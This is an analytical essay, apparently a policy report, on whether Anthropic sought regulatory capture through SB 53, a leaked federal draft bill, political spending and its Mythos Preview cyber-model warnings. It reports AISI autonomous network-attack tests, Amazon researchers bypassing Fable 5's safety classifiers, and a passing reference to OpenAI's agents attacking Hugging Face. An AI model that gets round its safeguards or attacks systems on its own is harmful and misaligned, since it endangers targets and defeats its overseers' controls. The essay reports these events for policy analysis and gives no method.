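| Company | Annual revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds on another company's model | $20 million | Nothing | 0% |
| New laboratory that trains a frontier model | $20 million | $0.8 million | 4% |
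| Developer just below the threshold | $490 million | $0.8 million | 0.16% |
| Developer just above the threshold | $510 million | $4 million | 0.78% |
| Market leader | $50 billion | $4 million | 0.008% |

Crossing the threshold costs a developer an extra $3.2 million a year. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, $16 million in new sales would cover that, so few companies would stay small to avoid the law.

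The new laboratory's 4 percent is small compared with what it paid to train its model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. The laboratory's yearly compliance cost is therefore about 0.6 percent of the cost of one training run. Any rival that can afford such a run can also afford to comply, and the law does not cover startups that can't afford one.

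Given these numbers, it is hard to argue that SB 53 protects Anthropic from competition. The duties would have to cost perhaps 50 times as much before they influenced a decision to enter the market. The law also does little to restrain the leading companies. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. A compulsory yearly audit would cost more, but SB 53 does not require one.

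### Proposals for a federal law

By 2026 the main dispute had moved to Congress and to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Anthropic had entered this dispute by opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company was lobbying members of Congress against the bill in May 2025. This angered White House staff at a time when most technology executives were trying to please the administration. The private lobbying was consistent with Anthropic's public position, and the company lost goodwill with officials who could hurt it.

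In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would set a single federal standard for developing frontier models and leave states most of their authority over how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's preemption clause could override three state laws on frontier developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that clause.

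Developers offered their own proposals the same month. OpenAI's blueprint called for tests for severe risks, transparency reports, outside audits and safety conditions on government purchases of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that these requirements depend on testing methods and measurements that don't yet exist. Until they do, a company can endorse the requirements without spending money to meet them. But proposals by people with nothing to gain also depend on missing methods, because the science of testing AI is young.

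Anthropic's proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results, accept independent evaluation and maintain security programmes. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the proposal's condition that Congress should not override state law without passing a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today".

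### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress, and the company confirmed this the same day. The draft would require frontier developers to write safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically inspect each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

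An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department. Only the department could then try to stop the model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

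Some critics have complained that the draft burdens startups, citing a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's. At the prices used above, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which many startups could pay. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the June framework covers only developers that also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget of over $1 billion a year. With those conditions, the lower compute threshold would bring in hardly any small companies. The spending condition also closes a gap in SB 53 by applying the full duties to a laboratory with little revenue but billions from investors.

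Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill objected most to its preemption of state law and its rules for blocking a model. The blogger thezvi collected reactions from people who had read the text in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, though he had not yet read it himself. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, said the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He read it as barring states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and as requiring the federal government, when it seeks to block a model, to show in detail that no alternative would work and the judge to weigh the harm to the developer. Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI threatens everyone's survival, also said the draft would make dangerous development harder to stop.

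Bullock was more generous, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, but weaker than a competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. Anthropic's version gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut models down in an emergency. It improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping evaluators at work continuously and giving them better access to information. Bullock's main complaint about the evaluators was that they would not need a government licence. If developers can choose among unlicensed evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to compete by being cheap and undemanding.

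Anthropic had a plausible reason to fear a strong shutdown power. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock pointed out that a president who disliked a company could abuse such a power. A company might want a judge involved because it fears that abuse or because it fears losing sales.

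The remedy test can help here because a less restrictive safeguard against abuse exists. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the blocking provision by comparing it to the government's powers over urgent risks in workplaces and chemical plants. In a second post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi included Cimino's statement and replied that under workplace-safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. A similar rule for AI would still require a judge's order but let the government act at once, and the company could contest the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft put more obstacles in the government's way than were needed to address the company's fear of abuse. Cimino agreed that the bar for using the power should not be so high that nobody could use it when needed.

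He also said that the draft took its threshold of harm directly from California law. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do come from SB 53, but the draft uses them for a different purpose. In SB 53 they define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and describe, so a high threshold reduces paperwork. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may ask a court to stop a model, which means that a high threshold leaves the public with less protection.

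Some of the criticism went too far. The draft's reported wording requires only a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but thezvi wrote in his second post that the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have triggered anything in the draft because it caused neither. Cimino added that developers would have to report any model that broke its containment and reached outside systems, which seems to describe that attack. He also noted that a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which thezvi accepted as a big improvement on earlier proposals.

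The draft's preemption of state law is harder to defend. It would replace state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Bores, by then a critic of the draft, argued that it was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and in some places weaker than state law, for instance on how quickly companies must report incidents. Cimino wrote that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic ultimately wanted enacted. If the omissions made the draft weaker than the framework, it should not have overridden state laws under the condition Anthropic itself had set four months earlier.

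Cimino said that some members of Congress will not vote for any AI safety law that leaves both federal and state rules in place, so a company that wants a law has to offer them something. That may be true, and circulating a draft is a normal way to find out. But critics expected the November elections to produce a Congress friendlier to regulation and saw no reason to give up state laws just before then. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language and leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

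Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-promoting laboratory, was now on the defensive. The company evidently still had influence in Congress. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold. The report doesn't establish whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill, so the episode is evidence that the company had access to lawmakers but not evidence of regulatory capture.

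The leaked draft does not fit well with the usual accusation against Anthropic, made by Sacks, that the company used fear to get rules that hurt startups. The draft's most questionable provisions would protect every frontier developer, including Anthropic's largest competitors, from state governments and sudden federal orders. If this was an attempt at capture, it was closer to what Carpenter called corrosive capture, which weakens rules.

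### Political spending

Both sides also put money into the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched the political committee Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports light national rules that would replace state laws, and its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards.

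Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist whom thezvi quotes. The remaining $40 million equaled Anthropic's contribution. With Meta's remaining $40 million included, the known commitments against stricter state rules were at least $140 million, three and a half times Anthropic's contribution. The comparison is rough because commitments are not the same as spending, and Public First Action has other donors.

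The donations show what each donor wants from government more clearly than they show why. Anthropic's $40 million is a real cost, but a company seeking a favourable law would also spend money on elections. OpenAI's position is harder to infer, because Brockman gave as an individual while the company asked for mandatory national rules. Leading the Future's campaign is stronger evidence of the direction of industry pressure, because its funders were willing to spend heavily against Bores, who wrote a law that OpenAI supported in its final version.

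### What studies of industry influence have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily over others. As means of influence, fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what officials discuss), thirteen direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information.

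These numbers count how many experts named a channel, so they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. There were also only seventeen experts, and they spoke before SB 53 or Anthropic's federal draft existed. Their concern about one-sided priorities is compatible with the complaint that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out other harms. But their chief worry was not barriers against small competitors, the danger Sacks emphasised.

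The AI Accountability Lab catalogued 27 mechanisms of capture and 249 cases, and found that the arguments accompanying them were mostly for fewer rules. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles it reviewed. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest were also frequent. Only one of the 27 mechanisms, "ethics washing", resembles the charge against Anthropic. It describes a company that poses as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action.

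The researchers' choice of articles affected their findings. They took 25 from their own collection of stories about regulation and capture, and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. Movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the first and 5 percent of the second. The Reuters figures better reflect ordinary news coverage, but coverage is a poor measure of lobbying, much of which happens out of public view.

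Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms for another 44, and none of the same for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion, so the final count of 249 depends a good deal on judgement. The study also counts violations and disputed readings of copyright, privacy and competition law as mechanisms of capture, but a company can break a copyright law without having any influence over the people who wrote it. The researchers say they can't show which mechanisms changed a regulation.

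People with very different politics support their finding about direction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, also identifies few attempts by technology companies to build new barriers. It considers capture of such a regulator by other groups a greater risk, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose work AI threatens. Studies that look only at AI companies give this risk little attention.

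In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies present technical safety measures, such as tests of their models and methods for aligning them with human wishes, in ways that direct lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This explains how a company could talk sincerely about danger and still end up with less oversight. The paper analyses legal and technical arguments. It doesn't measure how often lawmakers accept such arguments, or compare their decisions with what they would have done otherwise.

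SB 53 is a useful test of Yew and Judge's argument. The law builds on frameworks that companies had written for themselves, and it lets each company decide most of the content. But it makes the frameworks compulsory and penalizes companies that break them. The industry's voluntary standards therefore shaped the law but did not entirely replace it.

The most recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), analysed 2,664 public comments to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the output against examples that people had labelled. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, their comments should have contained more evidence than everyone else's.

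The study found that, in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so some firms may leave the formal argument to their associations.

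Self-citation was common in every group. Thirty-eight organisations, about 5 percent of those examined, made 55 percent of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so the practice does not seem peculiar to industry.

Citation counts are a limited measure of influence. An agency might learn more from one unpublished test result than from fifty references, and frontier developers are the most likely to have such results. The study's business category also includes many firms that don't develop AI, so its average may not reflect what the few developers do. Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the requests had not yet led to regulation. They note that companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, where they have larger advantages over other groups.

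## Claude Mythos Preview, a model its maker called too dangerous to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at breaking into computer systems to release to the public yet. OpenAI had similarly withheld GPT-2 seven years earlier, but Anthropic also offered its model to about fifty organisations of its choosing. Officials in London and Washington soon backed the warning. No other case in AI so closely fits the charge that a company frames a threat, presents itself as the safe custodian and wins official validation. Outside tests have since confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about the model's abilities, but it is less clear that the company had to withhold it. Within ten weeks the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off the model's successor.

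### What Anthropic claimed and published

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wrote that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon to people who would misuse them, with effects that "could be severe". "Too dangerous to release" slightly simplifies Anthropic's position. The company had no plans to make this model generally available, but it hoped to sell equally capable ones once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

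*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence from inside the company. One example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to handle video. The researchers wrote that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to use in an attack. Anthropic's announcement featured it as one of three examples but left out that assessment.

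They also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next best. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit (a method of attack that uses a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers ran this test without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains attacks, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Both models were tested without it, so the missing sandbox can't explain the gap between them.

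Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, short codes computed from its unpublished reports. When it releases a report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about what a document contains, and that the document could be empty.

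### False alarms, older tools and smaller models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, or how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. This matters because someone has to read every report, and much of the world's important software depends on a few volunteers.

Anthropic had published a related figure, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf. The company's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. The model had already discarded reports it judged false or trivial, and Anthropic sent the contractors only the most severe of the rest. The figure suggests that few false reports survived the filtering, but it doesn't show how much filtering was needed, which a maintainer without Anthropic's staff would also want to know.

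Errors in how a program handles memory are a large class of flaws, and software can confirm a report of one automatically by making the program crash. Other flaws are harder to confirm. Carlini and colleagues said they had not yet had a false alarm about a memory error in FFmpeg.

The clearest outside check came from curl, a data-transfer library and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. That is an 80 percent error rate, but the rate depends on how many flaws were left to find. If a tool caught every real flaw and raised four false alarms in any large program, 80 percent of its reports would be false in a program with one flaw, but only 4 percent in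 a program with 96. The curl maintainers thought there were few false alarms, and so did Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried the model on its own software.

Curl's lead maintainer was less impressed and saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the tools his project already used, which included several AI scanners. AISLE, a startup with its own AI security product, also claimed that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code for those models, which spared them the harder task of finding it among millions of lines.

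Companies that worked with Anthropic gave more favourable accounts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These companies had early access to a scarce product, and some sell security products, so they had reasons to be generous.

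Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. The organisations had also begun to spend far more on searching, so the increase does not prove a leap in ability. They might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent the same money on older models.

The evidence is better on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can use a known flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic had restricted the model. Anthropic's best evidence was therefore for the ability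 that worried it most, but its announcement emphasized the thousands of flaws found more, even though the improvement over older models in finding flaws is uncertain.

Gary Marcus called the announcement overblown, citing the missing sandbox and the results from small models. Both were fair criticisms of what Anthropic had published in April, although Epoch AI's later comparison answers the second for exploits. Perry Metzger, a technologist who campaigns against restrictions on AI, suspected that the alarm served the company's interests. David Sacks complained again that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics, but he accepted that the world had to take this threat seriously. His position is more interesting because he had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier and had no wish to flatter it. He was one of the few people on either side of the dispute to separate the truth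 of the warning from the motive behind it.

### Who received the model

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. Its eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised the organisations up to $100 million in free use, an average of up to about $2 million each, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

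Four of the eleven partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They also run or supply a large part of the world's computing, so any sensible list of defenders would have included them. Access to the model still gave the chosen companies an advantage. A partner that sold security products could offer its customers something its competitors couldn't, and JPMorganChase could repair its systems before other banks did. No law produced these advantages, so they are not regulatory capture, but they gave influential companies a reason to support Anthropic's way of handling the model.

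Anthropic wrote that no single organisation could solve the problem, and that an independent body might eventually be the best home for the work. In October 2026 it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

### The British government's tests

AISI tested the model before its release and published the findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the simpler tests, the model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest of these tests, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

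The institute had also built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", to test whether a model could carry out an entire attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack within a fixed budget. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

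In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial site.

| Model | Full attacks on "The Last Ones" | Full attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
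| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 in more than a third of such comparisons. There is more evidence for the broader ranking, because the newer version also did better on the second network and on several tests by other organisations.

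Some people concluded from GPT-5.5's score that Mythos Preview was nothing special, since OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public. According to Epoch AI, they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners received the stronger version.

These tests show that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it access. The test networks had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read the tests as support for Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. That goes further than the evidence, because AISI had planted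 the weaknesses in its networks and did not ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in the world's operating systems.

Whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model depends on how many attackers lack this ability, what else they could use and how quickly defenders can repair their software. GPT-5.5 has been sold without any known catastrophe, but this is only slight evidence that withholding was unnecessary. GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits, and victims often discover an intrusion months later. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to Mythos Preview would probably have led to many more successful attacks unless developers fixed flaws much faster.

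Testing a model cannot show that its maker is fit to decide who can use it. To judge that, someone would have to inspect Anthropic's security, its choice of partners and its supervision of what they did with the model. AISI's published evaluation of the model covers none of this, so it is not an endorsement of Project Glasswing.

### From the banks to an executive order

In the week of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the risk. The meeting gave Anthropic's claim official validation, since it showed the bankers that the government took the claim seriously. It was also a reasonable precaution, because banks are obvious targets and the officials would have lost little time if the warning had proved false.

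Bessent's involvement brought Anthropic political help as well as publicity. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Bessent raised the alarm about Mythos early, worked with the White House chief of staff to re-engage the company, and helped finish an executive order on cybersecurity.

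President Trump signed that order on 2 June. According to S&P Global (2026), developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early use. This looks much like Project Glasswing with the government added. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the order.

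The hardest part of the capture argument is usually showing that a warning caused an official act, but here the evidence is fairly good. A minister alarmed by Mythos pushed for the order, and the company that had raised the alarm helped to shape it. The argument also requires that the public end up worse off than under some other available policy, which is much harder to show. The order was voluntary, applied to every frontier developer and gave defenders early access. A critic could still object that a voluntary scheme postponed a binding one, as one would expect from Yew and Judge's account of industry standards.

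### The release of Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each exchange and blocked requests that looked dangerous. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error, and kept customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

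The release met the condition Anthropic had set in April, that safeguards should come first. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. Anthropic could defend this restriction as a way to slow dangerous work elsewhere, but it would also hinder the company's competitors.

Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduced the order's key sentence, which covered any destination and any "foreign person" anywhere. The order therefore applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave the company less than 90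 minutes. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were American, it cut off every user that evening.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report carried in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no facts to support this. Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models looks increasingly shaky* points out that he did not mention cybersecurity. An essay in the Harvard Law Review noted that the regulation he cited concerns a short list of countries, but his order applied to foreigners from every country.

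The department often sends companies private letters like this, mostly about chip shipments to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Ten days before the letter, Trump's executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licences for AI models. The government had imposed something close to the licensing Sam Altman requested in 2023, but on only one company and with no published standard for it to meet.

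### Why the government acted

Press reports gave a reason for the order that Lutnick's letter did not. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this the day before the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether the government had asked for the tests. Amazon had conflicting interests, since it sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's but had also invested billions in the company and earned money by hosting its models.

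Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The company refused, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Officials still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, Fortune (2026) reports.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. It also reported that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce that demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was wildly disproportionate. More than 80 security executives and experts signed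 a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI does such assessments for the department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view on 12 June, its assessment can hardly have justified the order. CAISI may have reached that view later, however, and the public has only Anthropic's word for what it concluded.

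The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that an Axios source thought the escalation had less to do with the security risk than with Anthropic's relationship with the government. Officials had complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how the company handled the release. The Pentagon's decision in February makes the source's explanation believable, but it rests on one unnamed person.

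The circumstantial case that Anthropic's warnings caused the order is strong, though none of the published documents states that they did. Lutnick restricted the two models built on the technology that Anthropic had described as a threat to national security. In April the company had named China and Russia among the states behind serious cyberattacks and argued that powerful AI could strengthen America's adversaries. Bessent, who had taken up the April warning, was the first official to hear of Amazon's findings. Without that warning, it is hard to see why a cabinet secretary would have spent a day on a few minor flaws that a much weaker model could find.

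If so, officials believed Anthropic's warnings about the threat but no longer considered the company a safe custodian. A company that frightens a government can't control how the government responds, and critics of fear as a business strategy seldom account for that risk.

In June, Anthropic argued that other models could do what its model did, as its critics had argued in April. This was compatible with Anthropic's own April claims, which concerned the most advanced attacks, because Amazon's report concerned simple ones. But the public had heard for two months about the model's extraordinary powers and had little reason to expect this distinction.

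### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company admitted that the classifier would also interrupt ordinary programming work more often, so customers were inconvenienced to close a gap that it considered harmless.

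*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three promises by Anthropic recorded in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls but did not say what would make him do so.

Anthropic also offered the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding mattered. If the government adopts it, though, the largest developers will have written the standard officials use to judge their products. Smaller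 developers would have good reason to read the draft closely, as would makers of open-weight models, who can't add a classifier to copies people have already downloaded.

The new caution also affected OpenAI. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warned that government control over releases could lead to capture, with only a few models approved. Its publisher disclosed that one of its own people sits on Amazon's board.

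### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

The direct cost of Project Glasswing was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The credits and donations came to at most $104 million, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it paid only for the computing. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion that February, so a 0.03 percent rise in its valuation would have covered the whole amount. Nobody has shown that the announcement caused such a rise.

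The larger sacrifice was nine weeks of general sales of what was probably the best model in the world. Anthropic gave up a great deal of money if it had computing power to spare, but little if its computers were already busy, because selling Mythos Preview would then mostly have displaced sales of its other models. Outsiders can't see which was the case. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic at first let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it, which suggests that capacity was short, though a company might set the same limit to push customers towards paying by use.

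In return, Anthropic received worldwide publicity for its product, closer ties with some of the largest companies in technology and finance, and renewed access to a White House that had shunned it. A company that did not believe its own warning could have found that exchange attractive, so withholding the model is only modest evidence that Anthropic was sincere. The 18 days offline were a loss, but Anthropic probably didn't foresee them when it gave the warning in April, so they are little help in judging its motives.

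Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 is more revealing. For a day, senior officials asked the company to take down a product they thought dangerous, and it followed its own judgement instead. It was probably right about Amazon's findings. But the refusal means that Anthropic had decided for itself when to be cautious in April, and that it did not consider a government's doubts a sufficient reason to stop.

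On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. A purely strategic company might have dropped that position once the power had hurt it. Anthropic kept the principle, but four months later it was showing members of Congress a bill that would have made the power hard to use. By then it had reason to fear abuse and also more to lose, so it is hard to tell whether the bill reflected a sincere belief or a convenient one.

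## Warnings about Chinese and open-weight models

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview concerned its own product, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also warned governments about competitors' models, especially Chinese ones that anyone can download. Restricting those models would help both companies whether or not they were dangerous. The danger is real, but it comes mostly from the models' capabilities and the publication of their weights, and banning Chinese models would do little about either.

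### OpenAI's request of March 2025

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) replied to a White House request for comments on its AI policy. OpenAI described DeepSeek, which had released its free R1 model that January, as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. It warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models and demand its users' data.

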